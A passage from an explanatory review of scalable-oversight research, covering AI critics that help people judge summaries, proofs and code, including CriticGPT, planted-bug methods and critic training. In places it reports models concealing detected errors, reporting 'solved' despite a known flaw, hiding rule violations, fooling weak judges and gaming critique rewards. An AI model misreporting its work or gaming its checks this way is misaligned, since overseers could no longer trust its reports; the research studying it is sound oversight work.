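The raters' disagreements also suggest that critiques may be no easier to judge than summaries. Raters agreed about 75% of the time on which of two summaries was better, and no more often on which of two critiques was better. A critique may still be easier to confirm than to find, but ranking critiques by importance seems to be as hard as ranking summaries.

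### Have later studies reproduced the gain?

No later study appears to have repeated the planted-flaw test on summaries with newer models. The closest experiment is in *CARE* (Bedi, Lin and colleagues, 2026), where three clinicians reviewed model-written summaries of doctor–patient conversations and hospital records, 25 each. For a random half of the reviews, software highlighted summary sentences that the source might not support, and source sentences that the summary seemed to have wrongly left out. The clinicians marked important omissions and edited the summary. The study used labels by GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, as ground truth.

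| | Without flags | With flags |
|---|---|---|
| Omissions that the clinician marked or the software flagged | 50.4% | 79.0% |
| Omissions that the clinician marked | 50.4% | 60.3% |
| Minutes per review | 11.4 | 11.3 |

The first row counts every omission that the software flagged, even if the clinician ignored the flag, so it is weaker evidence of success than it looks. Clinicians themselves marked only about half of the flagged sentences. The second row, which shows a gain of ten points, is closer to what Saunders and colleagues measured. All three clinicians improved, but if the flags had no effect, chance would produce a gain this large about 8% of the time.

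The flags did not improve the finished summaries. In a check of 70 edited summaries by GPT-5, editing had reduced the omission rate by about 12 percentage points both with and without flags. Clinicians with flags fixed more of the unsupported sentences (56%, compared with 47% without flags), but they edited flagged and unflagged ones at similar rates, so the flags were probably not the reason. As in the OpenAI experiments, the evidence that help drew people's attention to more flaws was stronger than the evidence that it improved the result.

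This study was small, its three readers were also co-authors, and its ground truth was imperfect. GPT-5 classified only 15% of the sentences that clinicians marked, and 18% of those that the software flagged, as omissions. A smaller model from the same family produced the flags, so the two models may have shared some mistakes, which would make the flags look more accurate than they were.

Another medical study, *Evaluating AI Generated Summaries for Cancer Patients* (Ahmad, Shyu and colleagues, 2026), had 19 clinical staff rate summaries of data from a cancer-care app, while a model separately scored 103 summaries. The staff did not use the model's assessments, so the study cannot show whether these would have helped. The model gave low scores for completeness mostly because summaries dropped the patient's name after the first sentence. Staff would have spent time dismissing these criticisms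 if they had seen them.

### Verdicts and evidence

A critic can also tell the judge what to conclude, which several studies suggest is risky. In *UniSumEval*, Lee, Yun and colleagues (2024) asked crowd workers whether each sentence of a summary was faithful to its source. Agreement between workers, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.28 without a model's verdict, 0.55 with the verdict, and 0.63 when the model also gave its reasoning. Workers overruled about 19% of the errors the model reported, and Lee and colleagues concluded that the workers were not accepting its labels indiscriminately.

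A year later, an overlapping team reached the opposite conclusion. Min and colleagues asked two experts to recheck 624 sentences from this collection, whose labels proved to be about 80% accurate. Where the workers' label was wrong, it matched the model's verdict 95% of the time. Min and colleagues attributed this to workers blindly endorsing the model's verdicts. But some sentences may have been hard enough to mislead both the workers and the model, and it is difficult to tell how many without unassisted labels for the same sentences. In either case, the workers' agreement with one another was a poor guide to their accuracy, because seeing the same model verdict can lead them all to the same mistake.

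Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), most of them at Google DeepMind, compared forms of AI help in *Human-AI Complementarity*. Their participants checked facts in AI output rather than summaries of a given text. An AI assistant made the participants more accurate, but they relied on it too much when it showed its explanation, confidence and verdict. They trusted it more appropriately when it showed only search results and evidence. The raters in the OpenAI experiment saw a confidence score next to every critique, which may have encouraged them to trust the high-scoring ones. But each critique also gave them a specific claim to check, which a verdict alone would not have done.

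Evidence also saves the judge from searching. The annotators in *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* (2025) spent most of their time looking for relevant passages, so the researchers helped them find these, and had them review their labels whenever any of several models disagreed.

The benefit remains unmeasured for legal summaries. Farzi, Dietz and Lewis (2026), in *Supporting Humans in Evaluating AI Summaries of Legal Depositions*, built a prototype for lawyers who review summaries of sworn testimony. A model lists the facts in a transcript, with page and line numbers, and marks each one as present, partly present or missing in the summary. This directly addresses the problem of omissions, but Farzi and colleagues describe the design without testing it on lawyers.

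The best legal evidence comes from a study of people checking case files rather than summaries. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) studied debt cases in Los Angeles in which the defendant had not responded. The court's attorneys have about four minutes per case to check that the creditor has met a list of legal requirements, and the files average 55 pages. In a controlled study, 66 law students did these checks with or without an AI assistant that recommended a verdict on each requirement and linked it to highlighted quotations and tables in the file.

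Students with the assistant were on average 6.0% more accurate and 25.9% faster per requirement. The assistant helped most on requirements that involved a long search through the documents, reducing errors by up to 62% and time by up to 34%. This resembles the earlier result on QuALITY, where participants could also look up the assistant's quotations in the source.

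## Can a model explain every flaw that it can detect?

A critique helps a judge only if it describes the flaw that matters. A model might correctly rate a summary as bad but write a critique about a misspelt word instead of the real problem. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, the 2022 study in which critiques helped raters find more flaws, also compared what a model could detect with what it could explain. The same model, with the same training, did both tasks.

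### Harder answers and better critics

As models improve, their answers contain fewer obvious mistakes, which makes a critic's job harder. Saunders and colleagues compared five models of increasing capability. Raters found nothing to criticise in less than 15% of the answers by the weakest models, and in more than 30% of those by the best. Even among answers in which raters had found a flaw, critics tended to do worse on those by more capable models.

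More capable models' answers were harder to fault, but these models still gave helpful critiques of their own flawed answers more often than weaker models did of theirs. Saunders and colleagues saw no strong reason to expect this trend to continue. The training data contained more critiques of good models' answers, but they thought this had little effect. They also did not know whether the trend would hold under reinforcement learning, which could reward a model for answers in which raters find no flaws.

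They ran the same comparison on four artificial tasks, such as adding six-digit numbers, where a program could check every answer and every critique. Larger models again tended to be better at criticising their own wrong answers, but the pattern was less consistent.

### Three ways to choose an answer

To compare writing, detecting and explaining on one scale, Saunders and colleagues used each ability to produce an answer and then measured the answer's quality:

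- G, for generation, is the average quality of a single answer.
- D, for discrimination, is the quality of the best of N answers as chosen by the model's own flaw detector, which estimates the probability that an answer contains a flaw.
- C, for critique, is the quality of the best of N answers as chosen with the model's critiques. A person decides whether each critique is valid and how severe the flaw is, and the answer with the least serious valid criticism wins.

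The main experiments used N = 2. Suppose a selector chooses one of two answers, and its choice then competes with one of the two picked at random. Half the time the random pick is the same answer, which counts as half a win. The rest of the time, the selector wins if it chose the better answer, which happens with some probability p:

win rate = ½ × ½ + ½ × p = ¼ + p/2

A selector that guesses wins 50% of the time, and a perfect one wins 75%. For larger N the ceiling is 1 − 1/(2N).

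Now suppose the flaw detector picks the better answer in 80% of pairs, and a person using the critiques does so in 70%. The win rates are then 65% for D and 60% for C, a positive gap of five points. In a net one pair out of ten, the detector picks the better answer but the critiques do not lead a person to the same choice.

For summaries, the measured gap was positive and stayed about the same size from the weakest model to the best, even though the method favoured critiques. A person checked each critique, so a wrong guess at a flaw did not count against the critic. Showing the person eight critiques of each answer raised C, but C still seemed to fall short of D.

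These results relied on raters who often missed flaws. Another test used the pairs of honest and deliberately misleading answers, where the better answer was known in advance. The best model identified the honest answer more reliably with its flaw detector than with the helpfulness scores of its critiques. Generating more critiques and using the highest score helped, but accuracy appeared to level off below the detector's. Scoring critiques for severity instead of helpfulness might have worked better.

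The artificial tasks gave mixed results:

| Task | What a critique had to identify | Gap between C and D |
|---|---|---|
| Add two six-digit numbers | A wrong digit and its correct value | Negative |
| Find values that satisfy a logical formula | A clause that the answer violates | Positive |
| Put words in alphabetical order | A missing or extra word, or two neighbours in the wrong order | Negative |
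| Answer questions about a text | A wrong answer and the right one | Negative |

A negative gap means that critiques selected better answers than the detector did. This probably happened mostly because the program that checked the critiques confirmed correct guesses even when the model had little confidence in them. The gap may have shrunk with scale on most of these tasks, but it grew on the questions about a text.

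A positive gap matters for training because the model can gain reward by producing flaws that its critiques never mention. Critiques could also do better than detection on hard tasks. If no programmer knows about a type of security hole, a detector trained on programmers' labels will learn to accept code that contains it. A critic might point out the hole, and a programmer could then confirm it.

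### Does the gap show hidden knowledge?

A detector can correctly flag an answer as flawed without identifying the flaw. Saunders and colleagues suggested that their detector might recognise a contractor's writing style and have learned that this contractor's answers often contain flaws. Similarly, people can tell cats from dogs without being able to say how.

The gap may also depend on how researchers ask for the critique. A commenter on the forum post *OpenAI GPT based LLMs show ability to discriminate between…* argued that the gap would be interesting only if it remained after better prompting, such as asking the model to explain step by step what is wrong. Current models usually reason at length before they answer, so the size of the gap in 2022 is weak evidence of its size today.

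Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of unreported errors inside the model. In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, they trained a simple classifier to predict from a model's internal activations whether its solution to a maths problem was wrong. Given one wrong and one correct solution from a model with 3 billion parameters, the classifier rated the wrong one as more likely to be wrong 95% of the time. The model's stated confidence differed little, averaging 4.55 out of 5 for wrong solutions and 4.87 for correct ones. Yuan and colleagues concluded that models detect their errors and conceal them.

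Their other results make this conclusion doubtful. When the classifier chose among 12 solutions to the same problem, it picked a correct one 62% of the time, compared with 56% for a random choice and 75% for a majority vote. With a 7-billion-parameter model, it did no better than chance. Saunders and colleagues had measured detection by choosing among answers to the same question because a detector can otherwise score well just by recognising hard questions. By that measure, the classifier detected very little. Wrong solutions tended to look more suspicious than correct solutions to the same problem, but the difference was too small to be very useful.

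Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *AdvancedMathBench*, compared detection with explanation more directly. Experts marked the errors in 888 model-written proofs of university-level theorems. Other models then judged whether each proof was valid and explained why. A separate model compared the explanations with the experts' notes, and agreed with human graders 96.7% of the time. These are some of the results, in percent:

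| Judge | Valid proofs rejected | Invalid proofs rejected | Invalid proofs rejected with a sound explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, highest effort | 21.1 | 73.3 | 55.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 21.9 | 70.6 | 55.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.0 | 49.0 | 39.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3.6 | 37.9 | 35.0 |

Across 11 judges, requiring a sound explanation lowered the success rate on invalid proofs by 12.3 points on average. About a quarter of GPT-5.5's correct rejections came with an inadequate explanation. But GPT-5.5 also rejected a fifth of the valid proofs, nearly always because it was too strict about conventional omissions or notation. A judge this strict will also reject some invalid proofs for the wrong reason. Claude Opus 4.8 rejected few valid proofs, and requiring a sound explanation lowered its success rate by only three points. False alarms therefore probably account for some of the difference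 between the table's two columns, and the table cannot show how much of it comes from judges detecting real flaws without adequately explaining them.

A model can also explain a flaw and then give a verdict that doesn't reflect it. In *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* (Yang and Wang, 2026), 14 models tried 30 mechanics problems that the researchers had made physically impossible. In one, the load on a beam should lift its left end by 3.49 mm, but a gauge in the problem showed that end moving down. Each reply had to end with the status "solved" or "cannot solve". Three recent Anthropic models, Fable 5.1, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5, failed to reject the problem in 12 of their 90 replies. The models stated the flaw in all 12, and in 11 they answered a corrected version of the problem but still reported "solved".

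A person who reads such a reply in full will learn about the flaw, but software that reads only the status will not detect it. Eight of the 11 replies concerned the beam and its gauge, so the result may not generalise well. Older models failed in more ordinary ways. In 14 of the 30 problems, Sonnet 5 ran a check that should have exposed the flaw but drew the wrong conclusion.

The wording of the options mattered too. Yang and Wang retested four models, replacing the status "cannot solve" with "flawed" and asking the models to name the defect. Three of the four rejected significantly more of the impossible problems, but three also solved fewer of the valid ones.

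### Rewriting an answer with a critique

A critique can also help the model that wrote the answer, as in *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners*. Saunders and colleagues asked models to revise their summaries with or without one of their own critiques. The model could keep the original if its flaw detector rated it above the revision.

Revising with or without a critique improved the best models' summaries but did little or nothing for the smallest models' summaries. Revisions based on a critique seemed better than those without one, but only when the model first wrote several critiques and used the one with the highest helpfulness score.

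With roughly the computing power needed to write several critiques, the model could instead write eight new summaries and keep the one its flaw detector rated highest. This worked about as well as using critiques. Writing eight revisions without critiques and choosing among them in the same way appeared to work at least as well as using critiques, and possibly better. The data were noisy, but a positive gap between C and D would predict these results, since both alternatives relied on the detector and did not need the model to explain any flaws.

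### Rewarding critics

The 2022 critics learned by imitating people. Researchers have since trained critics with reinforcement learning, often by rewarding the critic when its advice leads to a better answer. *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses this approach for code, running the revised program to see whether it works. *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement* (2025) bases the reward on preferences between revised answers, so nobody has to rate the critiques.

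Xi, Huang and colleagues (2025) found in *Critique-RL* that this kind of reward can improve a critic's advice without making it much better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Rewarding every correct final answer produced a cautious critic that left too many mistakes alone. Giving 1 point when a wrong answer became right and only 0.2 when a right answer stayed right produced an aggressive critic that was more likely to make correct answers wrong.

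Their solution was to reward the critic first for correct verdicts alone, and then for both correct verdicts and successful revisions. On a set of competition maths problems, a 3-billion-parameter model solved 36.9% without a critic. With a critic trained only by imitation, it solved 44.2%, and the critic's verdicts were correct 66.5% of the time. With a critic trained by the two-stage method, it solved 48.6%, and the verdicts were correct 82.8% of the time.

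Xi and colleagues also found that answering, criticising and revising used computing power more efficiently than writing three times as many fresh answers and taking a majority vote. This is a better result for critiques than the 2022 one, but fresh answers were not the strongest alternative to critiques in 2022. Training also required correct answers, which nobody has for the tasks scalable oversight is meant to address.

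A critic rewarded for correct verdicts may still give bad reasons. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a model to check proofs and score them 0, 0.5 or 1, with a higher reward the closer its score was to an expert's. They pointed out that the model could earn the full reward for a flawed proof while describing flaws that did not exist. They then trained a second model, the meta-verifier, to judge whether the reported flaws were real and justified the score, and multiplied the first model's reward by this rating. The average quality of the critiques rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the scores stayed as accurate as before. But the meta-verifier itself measured this quality, so some of the rise may have come from the first model learning to write critiques that the meta-verifier rated highly, whether or not they were more accurate.

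Kong and colleagues made a similar change and tested it against experts' labels. Their checker caught 67.3% of invalid proofs when it was rewarded for the verdict alone, and 72.1% when the reward also depended on the explanation. The test contained only 94 proofs, but the result suggests that training a model to explain flaws can also help it detect them.

### Rewarding a model for admitting flaws

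Shao and colleagues noticed that a model asked to write a proof and then assess it tended to call the proof correct, even when the separate checker easily found flaws. They changed the reward for the writer to:

reward = 0.76 × proof score + 0.24 × self-assessment score

The self-assessment score depends on how closely the writer's score for its own proof matches the checker's, and on how well the writer describes the flaws. A writer that rates a worthless proof as perfect gets nothing. If it rates the proof as worthless and explains why, it can get 0.24, and a perfect proof with an accurate assessment gets 1. After this training, the model usually identified the real flaws in its proofs of problems it could not fully solve. It could also improve its proofs by revising them until it found nothing more to fix.

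OpenAI has tried a related method in which a model reports its own broken rules and shortcuts. *How confessions can keep language models honest* (OpenAI, 2025) calls it a proof of concept. ML Safety Newsletter's *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* explains that GPT-5 sometimes had to report after a task whether it had broken any rules. Another model judged the report, and the reward depended only on the report's accuracy, so admitting a violation carried no penalty. The Decoder's *OpenAI tests confessions to uncover hidden AI misbehavior* reports that the model broke a rule and hid it in 4.4% of stress tests. Its confessions became more accurate even as its main answers got better at fooling a weak judge.

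### Criticising the critique

If a critique is too hard to evaluate, a judge can ask for a critique of the critique, like those the meta-verifier provides. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, tested whether this makes judging easier for people. Their 32 participants answered multiple-choice exam questions. Different participants then saw two of these answers with their reasoning, criticised them and gave their own answer. At the next level, participants also saw two of these critiques.

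Accuracy rose with each level, but so did the number of people who had worked on the question. The last column therefore shows a majority vote by three people who each criticised the same two answers, which takes about as much work as one critique of critiques.

| Exam questions | Answering (%) | Criticising answers (%) | Criticising critiques (%) | Vote of three critics (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
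| English reading | 49.1 | 58.1 | 60.9 | 60.8 |
| Mathematics | 66.3 | 82.5 | 90.6 | 86.6 |
| Chinese reading | 71.6 | 78.7 | 84.4 | 84.4 |
| Figure puzzles | 65.0 | 75.0 | 79.7 | 77.1 |
| Civil service exam | 69.7 | 84.4 | 85.9 | 84.9 |

The extra level scored an average of 1.6 points higher than the vote, or one question in each set of 64. This is weak evidence that a critique of critiques is more useful than another opinion on the original answers.

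Wen and colleagues then had people judge answers and critiques by two Qwen models that were better at the questions than the participants. On harder maths questions, people scored 43.8% alone, 68.8% after seeing two answers by the larger model, and 70.3% after also seeing two critiques. Their score fell to 65.6% with a further level of critique. On an English test, the scores were 34.4%, 67.2%, 64.1% and 71.9%, in the same order. Most of the gain came from seeing the model's answers, and adding critiques had no consistent effect.

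When models did all the judging, critiques at any level rarely improved on the models' first answers. Given one right and one wrong answer, a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters chose correctly 55.5% of the time. When both answers were wrong, it found the correct answer only 1.1% of the time. These models were not specially trained to judge critiques. Later that year, Shao and colleagues replaced all human labelling in the last two rounds of training with their trained checker and meta-verifier, and reported that the labels agreed well with experts' judgements.

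## Do critic models help people find bugs in code?

The 2022 critics learned by imitating people's comments on summaries. Another OpenAI team later used RLHF to train a critic for a harder task, reviewing code written by ChatGPT. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes this critic, CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 meant to help the contractors whose ratings train ChatGPT. The researchers chose code partly because people can judge more objectively whether a program has a bug than whether a conversation went well.

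In one task, ChatGPT had to write a Python function that opens a file only if it is inside the directory "/safedir". Its function checked whether the file's full path began with the text "/safedir". A directory with a similar name, such as "/safedir_old", would pass this check, and CriticGPT quoted the line and pointed out the problem. It also warned about symbolic links (files that redirect to another location) and recommended a different function for comparing paths. That function would stop the similarly named directory but not the symbolic link, because it also checks only the text of the path. Another comment on the same answer was that the program opened files only for reading, although the user had not asked to write to them. A contractor needs to know some Python to tell which of these comments matter.

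### Why the researchers planted bugs

RLHF requires people to judge which critiques are good, which is hard with ordinary ChatGPT code. Contractors may favour a critique for its style, struggle to verify an obscure claim, or fail to notice a serious bug that every critique missed. Many answers contain no serious bug. When two contractors compared the same critiques of ordinary low-rated answers, they often disagreed about which was better.

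McAleese and colleagues paid contractors to add subtle bugs to code written by ChatGPT and describe each bug as if they had caught it in a code review. The contractors also ran a critic model on the edited code and checked that it missed the bug in at least one of three attempts. The researchers did not enforce this rule strictly, but it made the bugs noticeably harder to find. They updated the critic twice during the project, so later bugs were tested against a better version.

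The contractor who planted a bug then compared four critiques of the edited code. Models wrote three of them, and the fourth was the contractor's own description of the bug. The contractor scored each critique from 1 to 7 on several questions, including whether it:

- pointed out the planted bug
- missed any clear and severe problem
- contained a nitpick, meaning a real but trivial flaw
- contained a hallucinated bug, meaning a flaw that does not exist

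The contractor also gave each critique an overall score relative to the others.

Planting a bug in code gives a weak judge one known fact to check a critique against. A contractor who could not have found the bug in someone else's code can easily tell whether a critique mentions it. Contractors agreed with one another more on this question than on the others, and having a known bug to refer to also made their overall preferences more consistent. They still had to judge the critique's other claims without knowing the right answers, and they tended to rate their own bug descriptions higher than independent raters did.

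Critics trained without planted bugs performed much worse on both planted and natural bugs, though GPT-4 rather than people scored this comparison. McAleese and colleagues suspected that contractors' disagreements about unedited code had produced a poor reward model.

### Training the critic and searching for more bugs

The rest of the training was standard RLHF, with a reward model fitted to the contractors' overall rankings of the critiques. As a result, the critic made fewer false claims than ChatGPT, but its critiques of natural bugs could also be less complete.

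The researchers compensated with a search each time the critic reviewed a program. A critique consists of highlighted passages of code, each followed by a comment, and the search forces the critic to keep highlighting:

1. Add the marker that opens a highlight, so that the critic has to pick a passage and comment on it. Generate n = 4 versions.
2. Score the versions with the reward model and keep the best k = 2.
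3. Force another highlight at the end of each surviving critique, and generate four continuations of each.
4. Repeat the selection and continuation until there have been d = 4 rounds.

The first round produces n critiques, and each of the d − 1 later rounds produces n × k. The total is:

n × [k × (d − 1) + 1] = 4 × [2 × 3 + 1] = 28

From these 28 critiques, the search picks the one with the highest value of:

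search score = reward model score + length modifier × number of highlighted passages

Suppose a critique with two highlights has a reward model score of 1.0, and one with five highlights has a score of 0.7. If a length modifier of 0.05 is added for each highlight, the shorter critique has the higher total, 1.10 to 0.95. With a modifier of 0.2, the longer one does, 1.7 to 1.4. Changing the modifier makes the critic more or less thorough without retraining it. The researchers tried four settings, averaging from two to five highlights, and used the one that averaged four as the standard version of CriticGPT.

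### Critics against contractors

McAleese and colleagues compared the critics with contractors from the pool that trained ChatGPT. These reviewers reported a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on a typical review. They could run the code and look things up in manuals. Other contractors then compared critiques of the same code without knowing who or what had written them.

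The researchers used two sets of code, one with planted bugs that they had kept out of training and one with naturally occurring bugs. The naturally occurring bugs were in answers where a rater had already pointed out a clear problem and given a low score.

| Code | Comparison | How often contractors preferred the first |
|---|---|---|
| Planted bugs | Model critics and unaided contractors | over 80% |
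| Natural bugs | CriticGPT and unaided contractors | 62.8% |
| Natural bugs | Contractors helped by CriticGPT and unaided contractors | 60.4% |
| Natural bugs | CriticGPT and ChatGPT as critic | 62.7% |

The published margins of error for the natural bugs are two to three points, but these are for 69% confidence. At the usual 95% they would be about twice as wide, and all three results would still be clearly above 50%. Two of these results round to 63% and are easy to confuse. The research paper's summary gives the comparison with contractors, while OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4’s mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) gives the comparison with ChatGPT.

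The natural bugs were less severe and easier for people to find, which is unsurprising since a person had already found each one. This probably explains part of the difference between 63% and 80%. CriticGPT was also trained mostly on planted bugs, and it learned to leave out kinds of error that were rare among them.

The count of planted bugs caught is stronger evidence than people's preferences between critiques, because a preferred critique may still be wrong. CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT both caught many more of these bugs than the contractors did. McAleese and colleagues thought the main reason was that contractors made fewer comments. Some contractors also didn't know a particular library, and some of the bugs were difficult. The researchers were sure that some people could beat the models. But ChatGPT's training depended on these contractors' judgement, so the comparison was fair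 for that purpose.

Larger models also missed fewer planted bugs. By extrapolating this trend, the researchers estimated that ChatGPT would need about 30 times as much computing power in pre-training, the first and longest stage of training, to match CriticGPT without the search. This is a long extrapolation, and it applies to the kind of bug CriticGPT was trained on.

McAleese and colleagues also trained classifiers to tell whether someone had tampered with a program. In the 2022 experiments on summaries, using a model's detector to choose answers had given better results than using its critiques. In the code experiments, critics often caught bugs that the classifier missed. In the 10% of cases where the largest classifier was most confidently wrong, critics still caught the planted bug about 54% of the time. The researchers concluded that the classifier was a poor measure of what the model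 knew and left the question open.

### More bugs, more false claims

A critic that lists more problems is more likely to include the real one, but it also makes more false claims. Across the models in the experiment, those that hallucinated more bugs also tended to catch more real ones. CriticGPT produced fewer nitpicks and hallucinated bugs than ChatGPT, but far more than people did.

The length modifier controls this trade-off, but McAleese and colleagues did not know which setting would be best for training. Finding out would have meant collecting ratings and training a model separately for each setting, which was too expensive. The best setting probably depends on who has to deal with the false alarms. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, argued that it is acceptable for an automatic check during training to be over-sensitive, but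 that a reviewer people use has to earn their trust. They also wrote that CriticGPT "wasn't suitable for deployment in practice", and described a later reviewer with access to the whole repository.

People can improve the trade-off between comprehensiveness and false claims by filtering the critic's claims. In the team condition, contractors started with CriticGPT's comments already in their review. They often deleted comments but less often added or reworded any. Their reviews were about as comprehensive as the critic's, with fewer nitpicks and hallucinated bugs. For a given rate of false claims, the teams were more comprehensive than the critic alone at any length setting. They still made more false claims than unaided contractors.

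The teams' advantage over the critic did not appear in contractors' overall preferences. They preferred team reviews to unaided ones 60.4% of the time, and preferred reviews by CriticGPT alone to unaided ones 62.8% of the time. These figures are too close to rank the two, but they provide no evidence that adding a person made the critique more useful overall.

If people mostly filter the critic's comments, a person and critic together can catch only slightly more than the critic alone. An independent experiment found this pattern with professional developers. Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, planted 48 problems in 12 Java and Python programs of up to about 530 lines. Most were maintainability problems, such as duplicated code or misleading documentation, and the rest were functional bugs. The study used 72 reviews by 29 developers with an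 average of 11 years' programming experience. They worked alone, with a review by GPT-4, or with a review that listed every planted problem but was presented as automatic.

| | No help | GPT-4 review | Complete review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems reported, average | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Planted problems found, median | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Different lines of code commented on, all reviewers | 484 | 371 | 407 |

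GPT-4's reviews mentioned 42% of the planted problems on average, and developers working alone found 50%. If developers had searched just as hard when given the reviews, and had missed problems independently of GPT-4, they would have found about 71% (1 − 0.50 × 0.58). Instead they found no more than they did alone. They kept most of GPT-4's comments and concentrated on the places it pointed out. The additional problems they reported were mostly minor. Two outside developers rated the severity of GPT-4's other findings at 1.6 on a scale from 1 to 3, compared with 2.2 for the planted problems.

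Even the complete review saved no time, because the developers had to check each comment against the code. Tufano and colleagues suggested showing reviewers an automatic review only after they have submitted their own comments, so that they still search the code independently.

The experiment was small. Under its statistical model, the odds of finding a given planted problem with GPT-4's help could plausibly have been anywhere from half to twice the odds without it. GPT-4 found fewer of the problems than the developers did working alone, whereas OpenAI's critics found many more bugs than its contractors did. This may be why relying on the critic's list helped OpenAI's contractors but not these developers.

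Newer models can avoid much of the trade-off. *RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) tested 12 models on 114 designs for small electronic circuits, written in the hardware language Verilog. Each design had a correct version and a buggy one, which simulation confirmed. The models saw one version at a time and judged whether it met the specification, without running it. Together they rejected correct designs 325 times and accepted buggy ones 59 times.

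The older GPT-4.1 missed 2% of the buggy designs but rejected 59% of the correct ones. Claude Haiku 5.5 missed 3.5% and rejected only 2%. When GPT-4.1 had to trace the logic and give its reasons before the verdict, its accuracy rose from 70% to 86%, mostly because it rejected fewer correct designs. Telling three of the models to trace the logic after giving a verdict did not help.

When models rejected a buggy design, 94% of their explanations named the real defect, according to an audit by other models. A person checked the explanations that the audit marked as false. The designs were small and had clear specifications, so the best models' low error rates may not hold for larger projects.

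### Rereading "flawless" answers

McAleese and colleagues also tried CriticGPT, without the search, on ChatGPT training data that a contractor had rated "flawless". Most of these answers were not code. When CriticGPT reported a problem, another contractor reviewed the answer with the critique, and in 24% of these cases said CriticGPT had found a problem that substantially lowered the answer's rating. In a separate test without critiques, a second contractor gave a similarly poor rating to only 6% of "flawless" answers.

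The 6% is a share of all "flawless" answers, while the 24% is a share of only those in which the critic reported a problem. McAleese and colleagues do not give the proportion of answers in which it did so. If it was half, the contractors downgraded 12% of all the answers. If it was a quarter, they downgraded 6%, the same share as without critiques.

The answers the critic picked out were probably worse than average, so a second contractor might well have downgraded more than 6% of them without seeing any critique. A fairer comparison would give these answers to two groups of contractors and show the critiques to only one group.

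There was also no ground truth for these answers, and OpenAI acknowledged that its trainers sometimes made mistakes after seeing hallucinated problems. The experiment is better evidence that the critic can identify which answers are worth rechecking. A contractor who rereads the answers the critic picks out will report a serious problem in about one in four, compared with one in 17 for answers chosen without it. Choosing the answers whose critiques had the highest reward model scores raised this rate further and reduced the number of hallucinated problems.

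### Picking the program that works

McAleese and colleagues also tested directly whether critiques help people choose the better of two answers, using competitive programming problems. They counted a program as correct if it passed a test suite. ChatGPT could rarely solve the harder problems, so the researchers generated many programs per problem until they had one that passed and one that failed. Contractors saw both programs, with a critique of each, and had 20 minutes to pick the correct one without running the code.

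Accuracy was slightly higher with the critiques, but the difference could easily have been due to chance. McAleese and colleagues suspected that the critic was at a disadvantage because ChatGPT had many attempts at each problem, while the critic had only one at each program. The critic was also an early version without the search. They did not test whether giving the critic more computing power would have helped.

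As with summaries, the critiques helped people list flaws but did not clearly help them choose the better answer. This is a serious gap in the case for CriticGPT, since RLHF depends on those choices. In 2026, *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* tested models as judges on similar programming problems. It found that a single critique could help a weaker judge, but only when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims.

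### How realistic are planted bugs?

Since the 1970s, programmers have planted bugs in code to measure how well their testing finds them. Suppose a reviewer finds 40 of 50 planted bugs and also 12 real ones. If real bugs are as easy to find as planted ones, the reviewer has found about 80% of the real bugs, and about three remain. If real bugs are harder to find, that estimate is too low, and a critic model's score on planted bugs can similarly overstate how well it finds real ones.

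Mahmud compared real and planted bugs on 42 of the circuit designs. The real bugs came from models that had tried to write the design and failed, while a program made the planted ones by changing a single operator. In 504 attempts at each kind, the 12 models missed the real bug 28 times and the planted bug 9 times. One possible explanation is that a swapped operator stands out, while a mistake made by a model writing the design is part of code that looks right.

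OpenAI's contractors planted much subtler bugs than these, and people found them harder to catch than the natural bugs in the test. But contractors had already noticed every natural bug in that test. Neither set measures how well CriticGPT finds the bugs that raters miss, which matter most for oversight. McAleese and colleagues acknowledged that planted bugs differ considerably from natural ones and suggested training models to plant more realistic bugs.

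Sonwane, White and colleagues (2025), in *BugPilot*, collected accidental bugs instead. They asked a coding agent, a model that can edit files and run commands, to add a feature to an existing project. If its changes broke any of the project's tests, they kept the result as a bug. The mix of accidental bugs was closer to that in real projects than the mix of deliberate ones was. The agent's changes covered 4.2 files on average, compared with 1.3 when the researchers told it to plant a bug.

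The accidental bugs were also harder to fix. Claude Sonnet 4 repaired 41% of them, compared with 55% of the deliberate ones, and GPT-5 repaired 53% and 68%. Sonwane and colleagues measured repair rather than review, so the accidental bugs might not be harder for critics to detect. But the method provides ground truth without needing a person who knows where the bug is, and it could give critics more realistic tests. Deliberate bugs remain common in research because they are easier to obtain. *Tricky²* (2026), a collection of programs that combine human and model errors, used models to insert bugs on purpose because collecting models' natural bugs on a large scale was not feasible.

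The programs in OpenAI's experiment were also short. The average answer in the training data was under 400 tokens, and no task involved several files. Each comment referred to one highlighted passage, whereas a real bug may come from several parts of a program that each look correct. OpenAI warned that even an expert with a model's help may be unable to evaluate an extremely complex task.

### Do better reviews train a better model?

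McAleese and colleagues assumed that ratings made with a critic's help would produce a better model. They didn't test this because they considered it too expensive to train one model on assisted ratings and another on unassisted ones, then compare the code they wrote. They noted that the assumption might be wrong because a critic can introduce a consistent bias of its own, such as a dislike of some harmless programming style, and a model trained on the resulting ratings would learn it. Unassisted contractors make mistakes too, but some of these differ from person to person and partly cancel out.

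In the closest later test, reported in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) had the same annotators judge which of two answers was better, under three sets of conditions and on three similar datasets. They then trained a reward model on each set of judgements and measured its average score on a group of benchmarks.

| What the annotators had | Reward model's score |
|---|---|
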